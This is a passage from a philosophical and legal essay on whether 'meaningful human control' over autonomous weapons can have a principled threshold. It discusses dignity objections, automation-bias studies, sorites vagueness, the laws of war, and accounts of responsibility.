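Shany and Shereshevsky accept that strikes recommended by a computer pass their test. They argue that even officers who defer heavily to the computer are choosing to defer, and that the formal ability to choose is what counts. Soldiers have always made choices under pressure from comrades and superiors, yet we still hold them responsible for their crimes. The people targeted also keep some hope, because somebody could override the recommendation. Shany and Shereshevsky add that such systems raise other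 serious concerns, especially about accuracy.

This makes their standard easy to meet but hard to reconcile with their rejection of target-class approval. If an officer exercises his agency by deciding to follow whatever the computer recommends, the commander at the river seems to exercise hers by deciding to rely on the munitions. They can reply that the officer may still change his mind at the 181st name, whereas she cannot recall a munition. That difference matters to the 181st man, but it has little to do with whether the officer or the commander made the more serious choice.

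Armies have strong reasons to speed up these decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data to help identify targets. The system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Faster preparation need not mean hastier judgment, since a commander could use the time saved to think, but she could also use it to attack more targets.

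### Experiments on deference to automated advice

People sometimes rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias, or reject sound advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion. Much of the research is about systems older than today's AI. Heller draws on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that complacency about automation affects experts and whole teams, that warnings do not prevent it, and that it typically occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. Another older review, by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that still holds, operators will check a munition's proposals less carefully as the munition improves.

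Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Heller notes that the crew had ignored information from their own combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending.

The largest modern experiment on the subject in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, and could keep their first answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation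 came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been through extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

As Shany and Shereshevsky summarise the results, people trusted a highly trained human more than a highly trained AI, but a less trained AI more than a less trained human.

None of this showed how soldiers behave. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.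 These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The idea that people inevitably rubber-stamp a computer's advice is therefore too simple. Training may help, although the comparison cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

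But independent judgment was easier in the experiment than it is at an operator's screen, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Someone who approves strikes on targets that software has proposed usually sees the proposal first and may never form an independent view. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not prompted them. A supervisor who fails to use a veto makes roughly this kind of error.

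A bigger problem with using the experiment as evidence about mercy is that it tested whether people notice when an adviser has mistaken a friend for an enemy. Stigler knew the bomber was an enemy aircraft. To test whether individual approval allows for mercy, researchers would have to show people lawful targets that the software had identified correctly, include a reason for sympathy with some of them, and measure how often people refused to approve the strike. Neither experiment did this. At most, they suggest that operators can think independently enough of a machine for mercy to be possible.

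A human can therefore approve more attacks individually yet think about them less carefully. If the commander spends 20 minutes on her order to strike the twelve mortar crews, she deliberates more than an operator who gives twelve approvals at 20 seconds each. To ensure both individual approval and careful thought, a rule would have to require the approval and also specify how much time, information and freedom the operator needs.

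### Heller on the idealised soldier

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Compassion makes no difference to a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet. The feelings that lead one soldier to spare an enemy also lead others to massacre civilians.

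He also doubts that sparing a lawful target is always good. Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German soldier out in the open, enjoying the spring weather. They decided to scare him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Mercy towards the mortar crews could similarly lead to deaths at the river crossing. Shany and Shereshevsky allow for such harms, and accept that a large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh the value of human choice.

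Heller proposes moving human involvement earlier. People who program and activate a weapon usually decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins", with time to consult others and weigh alternatives. Someone who approves or vetoes strikes as they happen faces many of the same pressures as a soldier in battle, and also has to cope with overtrust, distrust and wandering attention. He therefore prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which humans choose a lawful target or class of targets before the mission and make sure the weapon can do the task at least as well as soldiers could. In the mortar case, this means target-class approval with careful testing.

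A defender of dignity can reply that the objection is about who decides, not how well they decide. Heller grants that he cannot refute an argument of this type, because one simply accepts or rejects its premises. His evidence about human error therefore does not answer someone who thinks that even a perfectly accurate munition wrongs the crew it kills.

But if the reply is right and only the identity of the decider matters, an officer who approves 180 targets an hour is good enough, and human control can be merely nominal. If he is not good enough, the quality of his decision matters too, and Heller's evidence about tired and distracted people becomes relevant.

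Defenders of the mercy version can probably best respond by distinguishing two kinds of quality. They can require only that the operator attends to the people in front of her and is free to let them live, without claiming that humans hit fewer wrong targets than machines. Commanders can arrange for that, at least when there is time. If she has two hours for twelve pits, she has ten minutes for each, although the mortars keep firing while she thinks. Ten minutes seems ample time to notice something like a man holding up his trousers, and 20 seconds with a name on a list does not, but we cannot work out from the idea of mercy how much less than ten minutes would be enough.

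## Whether vagueness leaves no principled threshold

Critics of meaningful human control can generalise from the trouble with mercy. If we cannot derive a numerical threshold for human involvement from any version of the dignity objection, perhaps any line a treaty draws will be arbitrary.

Several states also told a UN meeting in 2015 that meaningful human control was "too vague, subjective and unclear", as the lawyer Rebecca Crootof reports in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). *Human-controllable AI* (2025) still described it as more of a "control philosophy" than a theory anyone could act on, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposed replacing the term.

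### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the charge against the standard runs:

1. The demand for meaningful human control rests on human dignity.
2. We cannot work out from human dignity which level of control is enough.
3. If the ground of a standard does not fix its threshold, the standard has no principled threshold.
4. So meaningful human control has no principled threshold.

If vagueness leaves no principled threshold, one government could require a human to approve each strike, another could require approval only of the mission, and nobody could show that either had set the wrong threshold. The lack of a principled threshold would not make autonomous weapons acceptable.

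Premise 1 is at most partly true. Article 36 first defended human control by appealing to the nature of law, and many people support human control because they doubt that machines can tell soldiers from civilians. Amanda Sharkey herself finds such doubts the most convincing reason for a ban, and thinks that dignity works best alongside arguments about law, technical ability and global security. A standard with several grounds might get its threshold from a ground other than dignity, such as the laws of war or the need to hold somebody responsible. So the argument can show at most that dignity alone supplies no threshold. That would still matter to anyone who wants a rule that will hold even after the machines improve.

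### Ambiguous, vague and silent

Premise 2 could be true because of ambiguity, vagueness or silence. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "bank" does. It is vague, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, to the extent that it has borderline cases, as "tall" does. A principle is silent on a question if it doesn't answer it, just as a rule about which side of the road to drive on doesn't determine how fast to drive. We can resolve ambiguity by choosing a meaning and vagueness by setting a boundary, but if a principle is silent, we need another principle.

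"Dignity" is ambiguous. Sharkey collected its meanings from philosophy, law and health care. In one sense, it is a worth that every human being has and nobody can lose. In another, people gain it through high rank or honourable conduct and lose it through humiliation. If we mix these senses, we seem to contradict ourselves when we say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity and also that no guard could. Writers also disagree about whether dignity belongs only to individuals or also to groups and to humanity, and about whether it is itself a right or the reason people have rights.

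What the mortar crews could complain about depends on what dignity means. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, the munitions cannot reduce it, and the question is whether the commander's order fails to respect it. If it is a standing that humiliation lowers, the question is whether being killed without anyone's approval humiliates a soldier. If it belongs to humanity as a whole, a parliament might protect it by deciding which kinds of targets a machine may strike, without anyone looking at a particular mortar pit.

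Sharkey also considers whether autonomous weapons offend dignity in a way other weapons do not, and finds three possible answers. Some people think all killing in war violates dignity, in which case no amount of human control is enough. Others think dignity rules out weapons that cause extreme suffering or humiliation. On that view the amount of control hardly matters, because poison gas would cause extreme suffering even if an operator personally approved every use. Only people who think the machine's role violates dignity have reason to ask how much control is enough.

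A promise about dignity can hide these differences, as one of Sharkey's examples shows. Scientists had called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on weapons. The university's president replied that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Sharkey points out that this might exclude only weapons that would break the laws of war, all further military research or, on an even stronger reading, any research in which AI replaces meaningful human control.

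However, choosing one meaning of dignity does not always produce a threshold for human involvement. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum says that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of each of ten capabilities, which include living to a normal age, moving about freely and not having one's emotional development blighted by fear. Sharkey argues that autonomous weapons would damage at least four of the ten. But Nussbaum's thresholds concern what a person must be able to do and be. A crew that dies in its pit loses the same capabilities whether or not an operator approved the strike, so these thresholds do not determine what level of human approval a strike requires.

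The Croatian lawyer Petra Perišić faces the same difficulty in *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025). She thinks the many uses of "dignity" share a minimum core, Kant's idea of a human being's intrinsic worth, but admits that people who agree on this core can still disagree about whether somebody has infringed it. She therefore turns to meaningful human control, while noting that states do not agree on what that means either. She concludes that a human should always be in a position to approve or reject a targeting decision, because only this preserves moral agency. This rules out munitions that nobody can call off. It does not clearly settle whether a human must approve each strike or only be able to veto it, since a supervisor with a veto can also reject a decision. Her conclusion also comes from her view of agency, not from the core meaning of dignity.

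The main versions of the dignity objection have different defects:

| What dignity requires | What it implies about levels | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming a person's worth or ability to choose (Pop's first meaning) | Nothing | Silent |
| An attitude to the victim as a person (Nagel) | A human should at least specify the kind of person who will die | Silent on whether a human must approve each strike |
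| Not expressing contempt, by current convention (Sparrow) | Individual approval, while people remain hostile to killer robots | Vague, because hostility comes in degrees |
| A human decision in "this particular case" (Heyns) | Individual approval if each pit is a case, and perhaps less if the whole attack is | Ambiguous about "case" and vague about how close in time the decision must be |
| An informed human decision in every use of force (Asaro) | Individual approval | Vague about how informed the decision must be |
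| A real chance of mercy (Heyns, Shany and Shereshevsky) | Individual approval or a usable veto | Vague about how much time and information the human needs |

Premise 2 is false of Asaro's version, because he names a level of human involvement. His difficulty is justifying it. If a version does not name a level, defining "dignity" more carefully will not supply one, so Pop's advice to drop the word until people agree on its meaning addresses only the ambiguity. The remaining defect is vagueness, which is fatal according to a very old argument.

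### From one minute to two hours

Suppose an operator studies a picture of a mortar pit, thinks about the men in it and approves a strike that nobody can then call off. In the first case, the munition hits the pit one minute later. In the second case it hits after two minutes, in the third after three, and so on up to two hours, which gives 120 cases and 119 steps between them.

If human control is ever enough to respect the crew's dignity, it seems to be enough when the operator approves the strike one minute ahead. Two hours seems too long, because she would be approving the deaths of whoever happens to be in the pit when the strike comes, and one of them may be trying to surrender. Yet a single extra minute never seems to matter. It would be odd to say that a strike approved 37 minutes ahead respected the crew's dignity but that one approved 38 minutes ahead would not have.

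Now write E(n) for "approval n minutes ahead is enough". The argument is:

- E(1) is true.
- For every n from 1 to 119, if E(n) is true, then E(n+1) is true.
- So E(120) is true.

The argument also works in reverse. If a two-hour delay is too long, and taking one minute off a delay that is too long never makes it short enough, then a one-minute delay is also too long. A general could use the first argument to defend a two-hour delay, and a campaigner could use the second to condemn an operator who decided a minute ago. Both arguments rely on the same claim about small steps, so neither is better than the other.

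Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap. The original version starts with one grain of wheat, which is not a heap, and adds grains one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the cases in such an argument must lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the vague word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

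Some versions of the dignity objection do not meet these conditions. If dignity depends only on what the victims experience, as Birnbacher's test suggests, a two-hour delay is as acceptable as a one-minute delay, so E(120) is true and there is no paradox. The series is a problem only for people who think the length of the delay matters, such as Heyns, who wants somebody to decide about the actual emergency, or Brehm, who wants attackers to stay free to hold back.

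Because the principle of human dignity is vague, it cannot give an exact number of minutes of human involvement that lethal targeting requires. One minute and two hours may still differ morally, just as a five-year-old is a child even though no particular day turns a child into an adult.

The claim that one more minute never matters is also open to doubt. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1% chance that the men in the pit leave for good and others replace them. The chance that the strike kills the men in the picture is then 99% after one minute, about 55% after an hour and about 30% after two hours. Each minute therefore matters a little, even though none lowers the chance by more than one percentage point.

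In some cases a single minute matters a great deal. If a fresh crew takes over the pit after exactly an hour, a munition that arrives just after the change kills soldiers the operator has never seen instead of the ones she considered. She can't set the limit there in advance because she doesn't know when the crews will change, though she could find out from a second picture whether they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to one way of settling them from cases that no inquiry could settle. If the same crew is still in the pit, whether 40 minutes is too long looks like the second kind of case, since another picture would not help.

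Most philosophers who study vagueness think something is wrong with the argument, but they disagree about what. Epistemicists believe there is an exact last minute at which approval is enough, but that we cannot find out which it is. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making "enough" exact. Each way produces a last minute, so it is true that there is one, but different ways produce different minutes, so we cannot truly say of any particular minute that it is the last. Degree theorists hold that "this is enough" becomes gradually less true as the delay grows. Many contextualists think the line moves with the speaker's interests or the cases being compared, which would explain why we never find it between the two cases we are looking at.

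A commander cannot get an exact time limit from any of these theories. But under all of them she can still say that one minute is short enough and two hours is too long, which the argument seemed to rule out.

The series changes only the delay, but real orders also differ in area, target description and whether anyone can cancel the strike, so they cannot all be ranked by how much human control they involve. Philosophers have noticed, similarly, that there may be no answer to which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in hue and brightness. Drafters who wanted a threshold would therefore probably need several, one for each way orders can vary.

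### Exact lines under inexact principles

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what makes a threshold principled. If a threshold is principled only when its underlying principle allows no other threshold, premise 3 is true, but few legal limits would pass that test. For example, legislators think people should be able to sign contracts once they are mature enough, but people don't all become mature at a particular age. Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in 2022. Both ages were reasonable, although 6 or 40 would not have been.

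An age limit can have good reasons behind it without being the only possible one. Legislators can use the principle of maturity to decide roughly where the limit should go, but they need an exact age because officials cannot fairly test everybody's maturity and people have to know in advance what they may do. If a threshold is principled when lawmakers choose it for reasons like these, premise 3 is false.

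Drafters could treat the delay before a strike the same way. Suppose they agree that a minute is short enough, two hours is too long, and anything from ten minutes to an hour is borderline. They could then reasonably choose ten minutes, thirty or sixty. If they think wronging soldiers is worse than losing some strikes, they have a reason to choose ten. A cautious speed limit similarly leaves a margin for bad drivers and wet roads.

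A legal limit settles what armies may do but leaves open exactly when they begin to wrong somebody. A crew that dies 31 minutes after an approval suffers no greater indignity than a crew that dies after 30, and the rule doesn't imply otherwise. Similarly, the police may fine someone for driving at 51 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, though nobody thinks that driving becomes dangerous at exactly that speed.

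However, this reply only works against vagueness. If dignity is a kind of worth that human approval does nothing to protect, it gives no reason to require an operator to approve every strike in the 30 minutes before impact, even though that rule would be as exact as an age of majority. Drafters must also resolve ambiguity before they pick a number. If they haven't settled whether a "case" is one pit or the whole attack on the mortars, they cannot tell which decision has to fall within the 30 minutes.

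A recent proposal for cyber weapons shows how much can depend on choices that the principle leaves open. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) measures human control by how well a state understands a weapon, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit its decisions afterwards. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted sum:

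MHC = w₁ × understand + w₂ × predict + w₃ × override + w₄ × time + w₅ × audit

The five weights add up to 1. The proposal also includes a compliance threshold, described there as "a normative design threshold, not an empirically derived legal standard".

Suppose we score two of the commander's options in this way, a two-hour search that she can call off and a half-minute search of a single orchard that she cannot. Both score 1 for understanding and 1 for auditing. The long search scores 0.2 for prediction, 1 for override and 0.8 for time, while the short one scores 1 for prediction and 0 for both override and time. With equal weights of 0.2, the long search scores 0.8 overall and the short one 0.6. If prediction instead has a weight of 0.6 and each other factor has 0.1, the long search scores 0.5 and the short one 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore permit only the long search under the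 first set of weights and only the short one under the second.

The formula is useful because people must state their weights to use it, but somebody still has to defend those weights. Dignity might help a little in choosing them. Anyone who cares about mercy should give more weight to override and time, and anyone who wants the commander to know whom she is killing should give more to prediction. But these concerns belong to different versions of the dignity objection, so drafters would have to choose between them or compromise before they could calculate anything.

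### Crootof's floor

Crootof doubts that states need to settle all this before they agree on a standard. She imagines three states that endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires informed human approval of each action a weapon might take, State Y thinks a human must be able to veto the weapon's actions, and State Z thinks programming the weapon is enough. All three could sign the same treaty. In her view, international law often develops this way, with states first accepting a broad principle, such as a right to life, and later working out what it means for abortion or the death penalty.

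Her case for imprecision relies on clear examples at the extremes. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does exercises meaningful control, while a poorly trained, uninformed person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on does not. Both examples are convincing, but a human approves every action in each, so they show that the quality of a decision matters without settling whether approving a target class could ever be enough.

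The disagreement between the three states is also worse than vagueness. If they all accepted that a human must approve each strike and argued only about how much information she needed, they would share a standard that had borderline cases. But State X thinks human control is clearly absent in a case where State Z thinks it is clearly present. Signing the treaty might start a useful negotiation between them, but it would give the mortar crews no common protection in the meantime.

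Crootof compares the standard with two existing rules, which forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules are clear in extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement in between. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The comparison supports her claim that an imprecise rule can be worth having, but it also suggests that such a rule may not settle the hard cases. Most states dealt with anti-personnel mines by joining a separate treaty that bans them.

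She proposes limiting the imprecision with "an interpretive floor", made up of the existing rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The floor does not set a minimum amount of human involvement. Under her proposal, states may add a requirement of human control but must not interpret it in a way that undermines the existing rules. She would reject any definition that put human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

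Crootof criticizes the definition that Noel Sharkey's group, ICRAC, put forward in 2014, which required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. She objects that this would outlaw many ordinary weapons, and quotes the remark that people have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". The definition could also lead a commander to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition that would endanger fewer people on both sides.

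In the mortar case, Crootof's floor does not determine which of the three levels of approval is required. All the civilians have left and the munitions make no mistakes, so an attack can comply with the existing rules at any level. If anything, her argument counts against the most demanding level. The mortars keep firing while the operator studies each pit, which puts the soldiers at the river crossing in more danger, and she rejects definitions of control that increase such risks. Her floor therefore limits how much human control a treaty may demand but does not set a minimum.

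Defenders of the dignity objection will not accept this limit without further argument. Heyns grants that machines might one day save lives but would still prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Crootof gives good reasons to think that strict control can lead to more deaths, but she does not explain why dignity could never justify accepting those deaths.

### Asking the public

If drafters have to choose a line within a range, they might consult public opinion. Public opinion matters most to Sparrow's version of the dignity argument, in which launching autonomous weapons shows contempt because of how people now regard these weapons.

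The largest recent survey, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and controlling a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers in four of the countries.

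| Country | AI identifies targets | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units by itself | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, so people care about human involvement in killing. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. This is surprising because agreement with "never without human control" was around 6 in most countries.

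Part of the gap may be due to different people rating the two items, because respondents could say that they were unable to judge a use. In Britain, 233 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system, but only 66 gave none for the general statement. The system was also defensive, which may have made it more acceptable. Some respondents may also have thought a system could be under human control even if no human intervened, since people had built it and switched it on. If so, they were reading "human control" as State Z does, but the survey cannot show how many were.

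The survey also cannot locate a threshold, because no question compared approving a mission, a class of targets and a single strike. Even the item that Jungherr and colleagues classify as having a human in the loop mentions only that AI suggests attacks, not that anyone approves them. A survey could test these levels by describing the same strike on a mortar crew to every respondent and varying only what the human had approved and how long before the strike.

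The results might still be a poor guide to dignity. Jungherr and colleagues found that principled opposition to lethal autonomy was associated with lower support for the autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17), while belief that AI benefits society was associated with higher support (0.74). The benefits included economic growth and helping political parties communicate with voters. If people became more optimistic about these benefits, they might well accept less human control over weapons, although nothing about killing soldiers would have changed.

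That would not trouble Sparrow, who accepts that his conclusion depends on convention. For the other versions of the objection, a survey is evidence of what people believe about dignity, and people can be wrong. Sharkey notes that societies practised slavery from ancient Mesopotamia onwards, but people have seen it as an affront to human dignity only since the nineteenth century. Anyone who thinks slavery always violated the dignity of enslaved people cannot let a majority decide what an army owes the soldiers it kills.

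## Whether the laws of war or responsibility can set the threshold instead

Even if dignity does not set a threshold for meaningful human control, the laws of war or the need to hold someone responsible might show how much the commander at the river must decide before she releases her munitions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of the laws of war matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

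These rules bind people, not weapons. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but argues that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. It treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that activation is the last point at which humans can make the required legal assessment. A treaty on mines similarly applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes.

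On this reading, a commander whose munitions hit twelve mortar pits has launched twelve attacks, all at the moment of release. One decision can cover all twelve, provided she can judge at that moment that every strike will be lawful. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise the necessary judgment before deployment.

Whether she can do so depends on the target. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons should strike only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and impact. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so it will almost certainly still be one two hours later. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a weapon that looks for such lorries may find one carrying fleeing families.

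A soldier can gain protection from attack within seconds by collapsing or surrendering, and there are many ways to surrender. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like a man about to shoulder it and fire. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that sending large numbers of autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

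This is a good legal reason for having a human look at each human target, but it doesn't cover soldiers killed in attacks on objects. A mortar is a weapon and therefore, like a tank, a military objective by nature. If the commander deletes "with soldiers beside it" from her target description, the munitions will target objects but still kill the same 36 soldiers. The ICRC worries most about weapons that attack people directly, so it might have fewer concerns about her revised order. Lawyers have grounds for the distinction, because a mortar is easier to recognise than a man's intentions. But if a machine's decision wrongs the people it kills, it wrongs them whether the software was set to find soldiers or mortars.

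Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and both can change while the munitions search. If one family has stayed behind in a farmhouse, the expected harm depends on whether the munitions find a crew near the house. The advantage of killing that crew depends on whether troops are still using the river crossing. A strike in the second hour gains much less if the last troops crossed in the first. The ICRC allows attackers to consider the advantage of related strikes in light of the whole operation, as when loitering weapons destroy radars during an assault on an air-defence system. Otherwise, attackers must weigh each possible strike separately before launch, which is another reason to limit the search tightly.

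The duty to call off an unlawful attack gives more support to human involvement after launch. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution by themselves. But attackers only have to do what is feasible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. The law does not forbid artillery just because nobody can recall a shell. If the munitions can send pictures to an operator who can stop them, the commander has a legal reason to keep an operator watching. If the enemy jams the link, the commander may still be able to launch lawfully, but probably only within tighter limits.

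These rules do suggest a minimum, somewhere between mission approval and target-class approval. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, besides enemy military vehicles, could trigger a strike. A commander who orders only "stop the shelling" may not know whether the system will strike just the mortars or also a church tower that a spotter was using an hour ago. She needs to know at least what kinds of target it will attack. For a similar reason, the ICRC (2026) regards a weapon as potentially indiscriminate if machine learning can change how it works after activation.

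But this minimum depends on the technology. The more predictable a munition is, and the more reliably it recognises surrender, the less the three rules require a human to do after launch. In the original mortar case, approving the target class is enough to comply with all three. The law therefore offers a threshold, but not the lasting one that people hope dignity will provide.

### Tracking and tracing

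Responsibility might provide a more durable threshold, because somebody should answer for the use of even a perfectly accurate weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their account of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot leave the house even to rescue someone fails this test, because his phobia overrides a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

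One condition, which they call tracking, is that a weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the system would detect children if they were at the target, and would not report any if they were not. A good record does not prove that a weapon meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail but relied only on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A munition might similarly find every mortar crew in a test by detecting camouflage nets, and then attack a farmer who has put netting over his fruit trees.

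The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. She can have this understanding well before the result. We blame a drunk driver for a crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, even if he could no longer drive safely by the time he crashed. But the same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the munition's weaknesses but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the munition can do, nobody satisfies the condition.

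Neither condition requires individual approval. Asaro thinks a human must decide close to the time of each attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control from far away and long before. They partly agree with Roorda, who argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. But they question whether commanders, who already have much to consider, would understand autonomous weapons well enough for those procedures to work. In 2018 they concluded that the robots of the time would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They left open the possibility that later weapons might be under such control in the right kinds of operation.

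What the tracking condition requires depends on which moral reasons are relevant, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open. If the relevant reasons are only those in the laws of war, a reliable munition may track them over empty farmland for two hours without human help. If they include Orwell's reason for sparing a man who was holding up his trousers, a munition probably cannot track them, and a person has to watch. The condition therefore cannot settle the disagreement about dignity, because people have to settle that disagreement before they can apply the condition.

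Wood objects that we control many things that do not track moral reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F (22°C). A colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold is coming to visit, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. To make the example more like an autonomous weapon, he then imagines a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. He wears a thick sweater on the day of the visit, so the thermostat makes the office colder. Wood says the thermostat was under his control, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning, and that he simply forgot about his colleague.

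Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this. They say that a system that does not respond to some moral reasons may still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of the people who deploy it, as the thermostat did by keeping Wood comfortable. They accept that a commander can have such control while committing a war crime, if she knowingly uses an incapable weapon and gets the unlawful result she wanted. But this makes the condition easy to meet. A munition that kills a surrendering crew along with eleven others might meet it if the commander did not care about surrender.

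Wood is right that we would blame him and not the thermostat, but someone can be to blame for harm they can no longer prevent. By noon he cannot warm the room even if he remembers his colleague. By the ninetieth minute the commander may be unable to save a crew that has raised its hands, though she will have to answer for their deaths. A well-informed decision before launch is enough if the purpose of human control is to make somebody answerable, but if the purpose is to prevent wrongful strikes, it is enough only when nothing important is likely to change afterwards. Responsibility alone therefore requires a commander to understand the weapon and set its limits, but not to approve each strike.

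### Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules

In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini published a model of human control that combines law, responsibility and dignity. They begin by deriving one duty from each.

They derive from the laws of war a duty to act as a fail-safe by stopping a malfunctioning weapon before it attacks civilians or causes excessive harm. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a human might catch some of its mistakes.

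Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a duty to keep somebody accountable from international criminal law. A court can convict a person of a war crime only if she had the necessary intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon behaved unexpectedly could argue that she had neither. They do not think states could fill this gap by paying compensation, because compensation does not punish anyone or mark the act as a crime.

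Finally, they argue that dignity creates a duty to ensure that moral agents, not artefacts, make the decisions that affect the life, physical integrity and property of people in war, including combatants.

In their view, no single level of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government had proposed that control at the planning stage was enough, but weapons would then be unrestrained when circumstances change after launch. Forbidding all autonomy would rule out defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. If humans only supervised, they would have no real control over weapons that attack faster than anyone can follow.

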